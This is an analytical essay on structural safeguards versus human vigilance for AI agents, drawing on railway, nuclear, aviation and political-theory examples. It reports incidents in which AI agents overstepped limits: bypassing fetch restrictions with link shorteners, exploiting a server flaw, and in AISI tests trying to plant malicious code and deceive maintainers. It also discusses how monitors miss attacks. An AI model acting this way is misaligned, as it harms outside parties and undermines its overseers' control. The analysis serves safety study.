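Improving a reviewer can also make it miss attacks it used to catch, whereas fitting brakes at one junction doesn't disable the brakes at another. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, look for attacks that its reviewer missed, and then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. When a reviewer's mistake reveals an action that the agent never needs to take, the company can prevent that action more reliably by removing the agent's access than by improving the reviewer.

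Someone has to make that change correctly. Richard Hines, Britain's chief inspector of railways, writes in ORR's latest annual safety report that a safe railway "is not created by systems alone". People design, install and maintain the systems, and their mistakes can make a signal unsafe, as happened before the Clapham Junction crash of 1988. Structural safeguards still need human attention, but at a time when people can work slowly, ask a colleague and test the result. The person who sets an agent's permissions may have a whole afternoon, rather than the nine seconds Crane had to save the database.

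## How structural safeguards fail

Suppose a company protects its customer database with two safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both will fail together only one time in 10,000, because the chances multiply. This is a strong reason to add layers of protection. But if whatever defeats one safeguard is more likely than usual to defeat the other, they will fail together more often than that.

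PocketOS's backups shared a storage volume with the live database and disappeared with it, so they were not the second layer they appeared to be. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

### The arithmetic of layers

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to estimate the effect in the 1970s, known as the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails when the company needs it, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other safeguard. The chance that both fail is then roughly:

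βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, where a single event disables both safeguards, so its probability is not squared. The second term covers the remaining failures, which are independent and have to coincide. If p is 0.01 and a tenth of failures share a cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The total is about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards.

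The table uses the same p and shows what happens if the company adds a third safeguard that the shared cause would also disable.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards fail together | Three safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

At 10 per cent, the third safeguard hardly helps. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause helps much more, so a company may gain more by moving its backups to a different supplier than by making another copy on the same volume. However, β is hard to estimate for automated reviewers, because companies lack the long records of failures that engineers use to estimate it for pumps and valves.

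### When one model checks another

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, and researchers have begun to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent of questions. A majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

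Voting would work far better if the models erred independently. Fifteen models that were each right 80 per cent of the time would then produce a correct majority on more than 99 per cent of questions. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did badly, since the vote also includes weak models. A company also doesn't usually know beforehand which model will be the best.

Using a different model as the checker should help, though perhaps less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap substantially more among models that are accurate, or that share a developer or base architecture. Claude Code's agent and the model that reviews its actions share a developer, Anthropic. A reviewer from another developer would probably share fewer of the agent's errors, but the most accurate reviewers are also the most likely to share them.

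Some of the agreement between models comes from bad tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23 per cent of the models. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test, so when every model gives the same answer and it is marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault.

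None of these figures can be used as β. The 87 per cent describes which wrong answer the models chose when they failed, whereas β depends on how often they fail on the same case. Reviewing is also a different task from answering, because a reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong. Still, a model that tends to give a wrong answer will probably accept it when another model proposes it. Human review has this problem too, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the automated reviewer.

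### Hazards nobody listed

Designers build safeguards against the dangers they expect. An automated reviewer told to look for destructive commands may be good at catching them but miss a command that sends customer records to a stranger.

In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether narrow instructions have this effect. Each of 64 written radiology cases contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When Shin asked four models to report everything clinically significant, they almost always mentioned the second finding. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the two OpenAI models mentioned the second finding in 8 and 9 per cent of cases, and the two Anthropic models mentioned it in about half.

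The effect varied considerably across the seven models in the wider study, and one flagship model kept reporting the dangers. Several of the others are now old. Shin points out that people have the same weakness. In an earlier experiment, 83 per cent of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

Shin's remedy was to add a second model and tell it to look for anything important. It restored every finding that the first model had left out. But he tried this on only 24 scenarios, and a model that misses one finding in ten would still catch all 24 about one time in twelve. Open-ended checking also costs more and gives people more to read, which is why companies narrow the task.

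An agent can also get around a restriction in a way its designers didn't consider. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several cases. Claude used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching web pages, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

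Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year, though it was assessing its own product. In response, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Withholding access also blocks routes that nobody would have thought to close individually.

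### Safeguards that stop working quietly

A disabled filter looks the same from outside as one with nothing to block. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this went on for eleven months. If people trust a filter in Nguyen's sense, they may not be checking it when it stops working.

A misconfiguration caused more serious trouble in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The tests, all built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet when they should have been sealed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

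It can be hard to find out what a failed safeguard let through. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is only partly reassuring because a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models.

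### Protections that create accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but an indicator light led operators to believe it had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically.

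Perrow identified two properties that make such accidents likely. The first is complex interactions, where parts of a system affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. The PocketOS deletion was tightly coupled in this sense, because it was over in nine seconds.

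Safety devices can make both properties worse because they add parts and connections. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, designers added metal plates under the core as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan found similar problems with backups in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. The US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so its crew could confirm that the base still existed if communications failed. In 1968, one of these bombers crashed nearby with nuclear weapons on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but Sagan pointed out that commanders could have mistaken one for the start of a Soviet attack, so the bomber could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

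Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no precise measure of complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that it fits very few accidents, and that ordinary management failures explain many of the rest. But the narrower claim that a safeguard can contribute to an accident is well supported, and Anthropic's tests provide a small example. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it reached real systems. Anthropic thinks the assurance may have made Claude doubt that they were real. The company now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", which remains valid even if someone has left the connection open.

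### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

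Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and the software acted only if a second kind of reading, of the forces on the aircraft, also met a set condition. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power over the tail. It also dropped the second condition, which left the software relying on one sensor, and the justification for the original design did not cover these changes.

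Boeing also counted on pilots as the backup. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the company had assumed pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, so pilots did not know the software existed. Even so, the crew on the Lion Air plane's previous flight had stopped the nose-down movements by switching off the electric trim motor, which MCAS controlled.

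The safety case for MCAS depended on human vigilance when it is weakest, with a surprised crew facing many alarms and only a few seconds to act. Advocates of human control can fairly point out that MCAS also overrode competent pilots on false information. Boeing's redesigned version compares both sensors and acts only once per event, with limited force, so pilots can always overpower it.

The accidents suggest a distinction that matters for AI agents, between safeguards that only block actions and safeguards that take them. A database that mistakenly refuses a deletion leaves the data unchanged, whereas MCAS moved the aircraft. Similarly, software that restores yesterday's database whenever it detects damage could wipe out a day of good records because of one false reading. A safeguard that can cause harm by acting therefore needs its own limits.

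### Relaxed people and moving standards

People may change their behaviour once they know that a safeguard exists. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, Sagan argued that extra guards can reduce security if each assumes that another will respond. Skitka's pairs of students were no better than individuals at catching errors, which is consistent with Sagan's argument. Sagan also warned that managers may treat added protection as permission to take more risk.

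In Anthropic's experiment, an automated reviewer let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. A company that switched to the reviewer would therefore let more through than before only if its agents attempted more than about eight times as many. Anthropic reports a far smaller increase in output among its business customers, so the reviewer would probably still leave companies safer, unless they also use it as a reason to give agents access to more sensitive systems.

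Standards can also slip without anyone deciding to take more risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found some after a flight in 1981. They investigated, concluded that there was enough safety margin, and flights continued. They did the same when later flights came back with more damage, and gradually came to expect damage they had once treated as a warning.

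Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that most people involved had followed NASA's procedures, so following the rules more strictly would not have saved the shuttle. The engineers took reassurance from the second ring in each joint, which was supposed to be a backup. But both rings could fail from the same cause, and the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened them both.

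A clean record encourages the same drift with AI agents. A company that has run an agent for a year without an accident may reasonably relax a restriction, but the record covers only the model and tasks from that year.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relied on an old judgement for too long in this way. In July 2026 it was running exercises in which agents try to break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.

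In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive the people who could approve it. A project maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

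These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and some tasks contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

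The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Real-time monitoring for this test might have blocked the actions sooner, but nobody had built it.

Defenders of human oversight can cite this case because a person stopped the worst attempt after the technical arrangements had let it through. Another person, a member of the public, suspected the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Advocates of structural safeguards can reply that no barrier failed, since AISI had chosen not to put one there. A block on outside connections would have prevented all 19 actions, whether or not anyone was paying attention.

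Both readings leave out that the maintainer was in a much better position than a programmer approving an agent's commands. The project's structure gave the maintainer a single suspicious submission to judge and kept a stranger's code out until a maintainer accepted it, so doing nothing was safe. The maintainer also had no deadline that depended on the agent's success. Even with these advantages, one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code.

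The case for structural safeguards is also incomplete, because the incident did not test the isolated environment that kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. None of the agents tried to break out. Blocking the internet would also have stopped agents from downloading the tools they needed, and AISI would have learned less about what the models could do. It now plans finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These are all structural safeguards, but someone at AISI will have to decide which connections a test needs.

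### How much the safeguards contribute to safety

Developers have to show that their safeguards work before anyone else can rely on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which act on aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm in many of the remaining cases. According to The Next Web, the company rated the risk as low, up from very low in February.

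METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

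The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed a different part of an earlier risk report, the part about AI automating research, and reached a similar verdict. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on evidence that appeared after the report.

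The conclusion that a deployment is safe can be right even when the argument for it is weak, but the reason people are safe affects whether they will stay safe. If they are safe mainly because a model can't do much damage, they will become less safe as models improve, unless the safeguards improve as well. A safety argument with several layers gives little extra protection if it depends mostly on one of them.

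### The regress objection

People decided that MCAS could rely on one sensor, and people left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. Cases like these support a general objection to structural safeguards, which is that they only move the need for vigilance from the person at the screen to the person who writes the settings. People have to design every safeguard, maintain it and revise it when conditions change, and they can do any of this carelessly. If a company adds a program to check the safeguard, someone has to maintain that program too.

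The weaknesses of human vigilance can reappear in the work of maintaining a structural safeguard. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in the environments where it trains its models, such as tasks that reward cheating, and people then judge the warnings. Anthropic found that these reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Their task was much like that of someone approving an agent's commands.

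Defenders of structural safeguards can accept that these shift human vigilance into design work, and argue that it is better used there because design work is periodic, collective and testable. Developers can also halt design work for weeks to fix problems, whereas they cannot pause an agent that long before each command. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system around them. They found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

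A second engineer can also examine an agent's settings a week later, and an outside specialist can attack them. Testing can also happen in advance. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.

This is a good reply, but each part has limits. Periodic reviews go out of date, as they did at AISI, so their frequency has to match the pace at which models change. Several people can share one mistaken assumption, or leave the checking to each other. Tests work best for questions with clear answers, such as whether an account can delete a table. Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system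 might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on existing benchmarks because training taught them to game the tests.

A design error also affects more commands than a lapse of attention. A tired watcher may miss one command and catch the next, but a wrong permission lets through every command of that kind until someone corrects it. The correction applies just as widely, which is the advantage the railways gained from fitting brakes at thousands of signals. A company that relies on structural safeguards therefore needs to find its design errors early, while an agent's mistakes are still small enough to undo.

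## The argument for building distrust into institutions

Someone has to set an AI agent's permissions, and that person may be careless or may benefit from setting them badly. Political thinkers faced the same problem when designing governments. Officials need enough power to enforce the law, and everyone else needs some protection from those officials. Many writers concluded that it was safer to design offices in which bad people could do little harm than to rely on finding good people. Theorists now call this institutionalised distrust, which means designing an institution on the assumption that its members may err or act badly.

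### Knaves and angels

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave, someone who acts only from private interest. Hume argued that citizens protected only by their rulers' good will have no protection at all. His remedy was to divide power so skilfully that each body would serve the public by pursuing its own interest.

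Hume did not believe that everyone was a knave, and he thought it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He offered two explanations. First, concern for their honour restrains most people in private life, but members of a party can count on its approval for whatever helps it, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents' complaints. Second, a senate acts by majority vote, so if self-interest sways 51 of its 100 members, the senate acts as though it had swayed all of them. Hume expected self-interest to sway the majority every time.

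James Madison defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds in 1788, in *The Federalist No. 51*. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but the editors at Founders Online think the evidence favours Madison.) "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote. Since the people who govern are not angels either, he argued, each branch needs the means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use those means. A branch should therefore have little say in who sits in the other branches and no control over their pay. Then a senator who defends the Senate's powers out of ambition also protects the public. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government and called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions".

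Hume and Madison's reasoning amounts to roughly this:

1. Anyone who holds power over others may at some point use it badly.
2. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who will do so, or when.
3. Serious misuse of power does much more harm than unnecessary checks do.
4. Some checks limit misuse without relying on the good character of the people they restrain.
5. Therefore, an institution that can do serious harm should have such checks, even if most of its members are honest.

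Someone can accept this argument and still think well of people. A bank's managers may require two employees to open the vault even if they trust both of them. But the argument depends on misuse doing much more harm than the checks do, so it is weaker where mistakes are small and easy to undo.

Madison's checks also need people to pay attention. He compared each official's private interest to a sentry guarding the public's rights, so his structure gives people a reason to keep watch. An employee who approves an agent's commands often has the opposite motive, because refusing one delays the work. Madison also doubted that an absolute veto over new laws would be enough to protect the executive, partly because the person holding it might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions. Programmers who can refuse any command but approve nearly all of them are in a similar position.

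### How distrust can support trust

In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997) argued that citizens can trust a democracy because distrust is part of its design. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers are all designed on the assumption that officials may fail. They also work like insurance, because a citizen can risk trusting a stranger in office knowing that, if the trust proves misplaced, voters can remove the official or the citizen can go to court.

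Sztompka added that built-in distrust works best when people rarely invoke it and keep it for serious breaches of trust. A hard limit on an AI agent fits that description well, since nobody notices it until the agent attempts something forbidden. Permission prompts, however, require a person to be suspicious hundreds of times a day.

It is less clear that institutionalised distrust produces trust in practice. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka later called it a puzzle that trust in rulers had declined while democracy was spreading. Trust might have fallen further without the checks, but they evidently don't guarantee trust. In *Rethinking political distrust*, Bertsou separates the "liberal distrust" that benefits democracy from citizens' actual distrust of their governments, which threatens it. The two may be hard to keep apart. Ahrens, in a dissertation on *The Federalist*, suggests that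 distrust can spread from institutions to relations between citizens, citing the American two-party system as an example.

People can also trust a system too much. Johann Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human approves everything. In her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argues that audits are not worth having if they encourage trust in the untrustworthy. A company or government should therefore judge a safeguard by whether it makes the system more trustworthy, and treat any gain in public trust as a separate matter.

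### Six principles in a benefits office

Laux applies Sztompka's idea to the people who oversee AI. He reduces Sztompka's twelve principles of democratic government to six, which are meant to protect against overseers who lack competence or have bad incentives. Suppose a city uses an AI agent to decide claims for housing benefit. The agent reads each application and checks the claimant's payslips and rent. A caseworker has to approve every refusal before the city sends it.

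Under the principle of justification, the city would have to explain in writing why it uses the agent and show that its caseworkers can catch the agent's mistakes. It could test the caseworkers on old claims with known errors, much as Ben Green proposed for government algorithms. This works well for errors such as a payslip counted twice. Testing whether caseworkers protect claimants from unfair treatment is much harder, because people disagree about what is fair. Laux warns that a written justification can make such questions look more settled than they are.

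The city also pays an outside firm to audit the agent. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client, so under the principle of periodical mandates the city would replace the firm after, say, three years. The new auditors would know less about the agent than the old ones did. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions protect against individuals with bad motives, since it is harder to corrupt a jury of twelve than a single juror. They can also improve accuracy, but only under certain conditions. Suppose three caseworkers independently review a wrongful refusal and decide by majority vote. If each would spot the error 80 per cent of the time, the majority spots it about 90 per cent of the time. But if long hours have reduced each of them to 40 per cent, the majority spots it only 35 per cent of the time, worse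 than one caseworker alone. Letting any of the three block a refusal would raise the figure to 78 per cent, but would also block more correct refusals.

The EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Laux points out that two people are usually too few for pooling their judgements to improve accuracy, so the rule makes more sense as a protection against bad motives.

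Laux uses "limited competence" to mean limited powers. The office that runs the agent would not decide appeals against its decisions, and the auditors could have a claim reopened but could not rewrite the eligibility rules. The city could likewise let the agent grant claims but only draft refusals. Laux would also like several oversight bodies with similar technical skill, so that they can check each other, and thinks competition between private ones might work. His example is Airbus and Boeing, which developed rival approaches to whether pilots can override automation. The example is only partly encouraging, because competition with Airbus also pressured Boeing to release the 737 MAX quickly.

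Laux pairs justiciability, the possibility of taking a grievance to court, with accountability. A claimant could appeal against a refusal, and caseworkers and auditors would have to answer for serious failures, perhaps through liability rules. Appeals come closest to Madison's sentry because the person looking for errors has a strong interest in finding them. But claimants who receive too much money have no reason to appeal, so appeals will mostly uncover wrongful refusals. To appeal effectively, claimants also need to know why the agent refused them.

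Finally, transparency would require the city to publish how its caseworkers review refusals, how often they overturn them and how well they did in tests. The city would also disclose any other AI system they use to help with the reviews. Organisations have an incentive to exaggerate how much people are involved, and without this information a claimant can't tell whether a caseworker considered the refusal or just clicked "approve".

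### Inattention and self-interest

Hume and Madison worried mainly about officials who would abuse their power for their own benefit. The caseworker in the benefits office is more likely to miss an error because it appears in the sixtieth refusal of the day. The threat of punishment may deter someone planning to cheat, but it does less for people who don't know they are missing anything. The table shows roughly how each principle applies to abuse of power and to missed errors.

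| Principle | Against self-interest | Against inattention |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Makes it harder to adopt a scheme that nobody could defend in public | Helps a good deal if the city tests how many errors caseworkers catch |
| Periodical mandates | Gives auditors less reason to please their client | Does little, and new auditors know less |
| Collective decisions | Makes bribery and pressure harder | Helps if people judge separately and are fairly accurate |
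| Limited powers | Reduces what a dishonest official can gain | Reduces the damage from a mistake |
| Justiciability and accountability | Deters officials who fear exposure | Corrects errors that claimants notice |
| Transparency | Exposes conflicts of interest | Can reveal caseworkers who approve everything |

Laux is more confident that the principles improve overseers' incentives than that they make overseers more competent. However, he groups tiredness, boredom and lack of time with incentives. The vigilance experiments suggest that better motives alone would not stop tired caseworkers from missing errors.

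The general argument still holds when the concern is inattention rather than self-interest, and is in some ways easier to accept. Its opening premise becomes that anyone who holds power over others may make mistakes, which hardly anyone would deny or find insulting. But the argument then gives less support to checks that work only by deterring people, which lose much of their value. A spending cap or an appeal still works whether the wrong decision came from greed or fatigue.

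The city can distrust the agent on the same grounds, since a limit on the agent's powers works whatever caused it to go wrong. Madison's use of rival ambitions is harder to apply, because two copies of a model have no competing careers to make them watch each other and are likely to make the same mistakes. The city doesn't have to distrust the agent in everything. Paaßen and colleagues argue that people can reasonably trust an AI system with the tasks its developers trained it for while distrusting it with other tasks. The city might let the agent add up payslips unchecked but not decide whether two people who share a flat are a couple.

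Self-interest matters more with the company that supplies the agent. If it also supplies the automated reviewer and the figures on how well the reviewer works, it gains from making all three look good. In *On Speaking Softly and Carrying Big Sticks*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1997) argued for extending the separation of powers to private institutions, which theorists had neglected. Here, the city would have someone else test the reviewer and would keep the right to publish the results.

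Claimants can't protect themselves by going elsewhere, because the city has only one benefits office. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, notes that people's behaviour is poor evidence of trust when they have no choice. The city therefore shouldn't take a steady flow of applications as a sign that people trust its agent.

### When checks make people worse

Hume's argument relies on an unstated assumption that checks don't make people behave worse. The economist Bruno Frey denied this in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). He argued that laws based on distrust can destroy civic virtue, the willingness to do one's part without being forced to, and so may turn more citizens into knaves.

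Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, describe two ways control can weaken people's own motivation. People who feel controlled stop relying on their own motives, since the outside pressure is already reason enough to act. They may also feel that nobody recognises their competence or good intentions, which lowers their self-esteem and gives them less reason to make an effort. Dinner guests who offered to pay their host would damage the friendship in a similar way. Frey and his co-authors add that the damage can spread to activities the rules don't cover.

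A caseworker might telephone claimants when something in their papers looks odd. If the city then starts timing every review and has a supervisor countersign each decision, the caseworker may conclude that finding errors is now the system's job, do what the procedure requires and stop calling. Those calls may have been the only way to discover that a claimant had misunderstood a question, and neither new check replaces them. If errors then rise, managers may see this as proof that they were right to distrust their staff, and add more checks.

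There is evidence for crowding out. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time and came to see lateness as something they could pay for. Frey and a co-author reviewed the evidence and found crowding effects in many areas of life. They concluded that in specific cases these effects outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive.

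Frey and colleagues also compared tax evasion in Switzerland's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the roughly one-third of cantons where citizens had the most power to vote directly on laws, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after adjusting for tax rates, audits, fines and other factors. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect.

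The Swiss result is weaker support for the objection than it may seem. The cantons' constitutions were not randomly assigned, and people who already cooperated well might both favour direct democracy and pay their taxes. Referendums also let citizens overrule their representatives, so the cantons with the least tax evasion combined greater trust in citizens with a check on politicians.

Crowding out may also depend on how strict the checks are. In a laboratory experiment on contracts, Bohnet and Frey found support for a model in which people keep their promises when enforcement is weak or strong, but not when it is in between. Weak enforcement lets trustworthiness develop, strong enforcement makes it unnecessary, and moderate enforcement undermines it without replacing it. If this holds in offices, a city that inspects one in every few hundred decisions could be worse off than one that either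 relies on its caseworkers or makes serious errors impossible. But reviewing claims is quite different from keeping a contract in a laboratory, so the result is only a reason to be wary of moderate checks.

O'Neill raised a related concern in the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, arguing that Britain's new systems of targets, audits and league tables were damaging the work they were supposed to improve. Those who set the targets chose things that were easy to measure. Schools then had a reason to pick easier exams, and hospitals had a reason to treat the patients who would shorten waiting lists fastest, even when others needed care more. Police procedures for preparing cases took so long that officers could prepare fewer of them.

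This problem arises even when people keep their sense of duty. A conscientious caseworker who must overturn a monthly quota of refusals will look for simple mistakes, because a difficult case takes all afternoon and counts as only one. O'Neill also raised a form of the regress objection, arguing that every guarantee is incomplete and must in the end rest on trust.

O'Neill's examples are persuasive, but she did not measure how much professional work had suffered overall. She also pointed out that the public reported more mistrust as accountability expanded. This evidence is awkward for her because she argued in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust.

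### Checks that leave room for judgement

Neither critic wanted to abolish checks. Frey accepted that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, as long as it also conveys trust. O'Neill called for "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it. In the benefits office, an experienced caseworker from another city could read twenty complete files and discuss them with the person who handled them. This would reveal more than a count of overturned refusals, but it would cost more and be harder to compare between offices. Two caseworkers with the same training might also miss the same mistakes.

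Frey and colleagues found that people respond better to rules they helped make. Caseworkers could help decide which refusals need a second opinion, and they probably know better than their managers which cases go wrong.

Another reply is to direct distrust at roles instead of people. Braithwaite (1998) argued that building distrust into institutions allows people to trust each other more in daily life. If every refusal above a certain sum needs two signatures, including refusals the director handles, asking a colleague to sign is not an accusation. A check can even help honest people. For example, a caseworker whose manager wants more refusals can point out that an independent auditor will read them.

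This reply addresses the insult, since a rule that applies to everyone implies nothing about anyone's honesty. It addresses the control less well, because caseworkers may still feel that they no longer decide anything for themselves. However, Frey and colleagues report that crowding out is worse when the person imposing a control deals closely with the people under it, which suggests that an impersonal limit in the software would do less harm than a supervisor watching caseworkers work.

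Defenders and critics of institutionalised distrust thus disagree less than it may seem. Laux wants to prevent the worst outcomes and improve overseers' performance, and says explicitly that his principles are no argument for removing human control. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much a particular check changes the people who work under it. This matters little for limits on the agent, because caseworkers lose nothing when the city denies the software the power to send refusals, and they may gain some discretion. It matters much more for timing caseworkers' reviews or scoring them on planted errors, and the evidence from tax, day care and contracts can't settle how they would react. A city could find out by monitoring half of its teams more closely, then comparing how many errors each half catches and how many telephone calls each makes that no rule requires.

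## What a person contributes besides catching errors

Suppose a city tests its caseworkers and finds that an automated reviewer catches far more wrongful refusals of housing benefit than they do. If the caseworkers are there only to catch errors, the city could remove them and lose little. Many people would still object if the city stopped paying someone's rent without a person considering the case. If the reviewer is more accurate, their objection needs a reason other than accuracy.

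### Nine roles for a person

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person into an automated decision. They complain that lawmakers rarely say which reason they have in mind, so nobody can judge whether the person is doing any good. The table applies their list to the benefits office and adds when each role requires attention.

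| Role | What the caseworker does | When attention is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Notices that the agent counted a payslip twice | Before the refusal goes out, or on appeal if the city can undo the harm |
| Resilience | Handles claims by hand when the agent breaks down | During the breakdown |
| Justification | Explains to the claimant why the city refused | When the claimant asks |
| Dignity | Treats the claimant as a person and not just a file | At the decision or at a later hearing, depending on the argument |
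| Accountability | Answers for the refusal | Early enough to change the outcome, if the blame is to be fair |
| Standing in | Shows the public that the city has done something about the risks | None |
| Friction | Slows the agent, which has to wait for approval | None |
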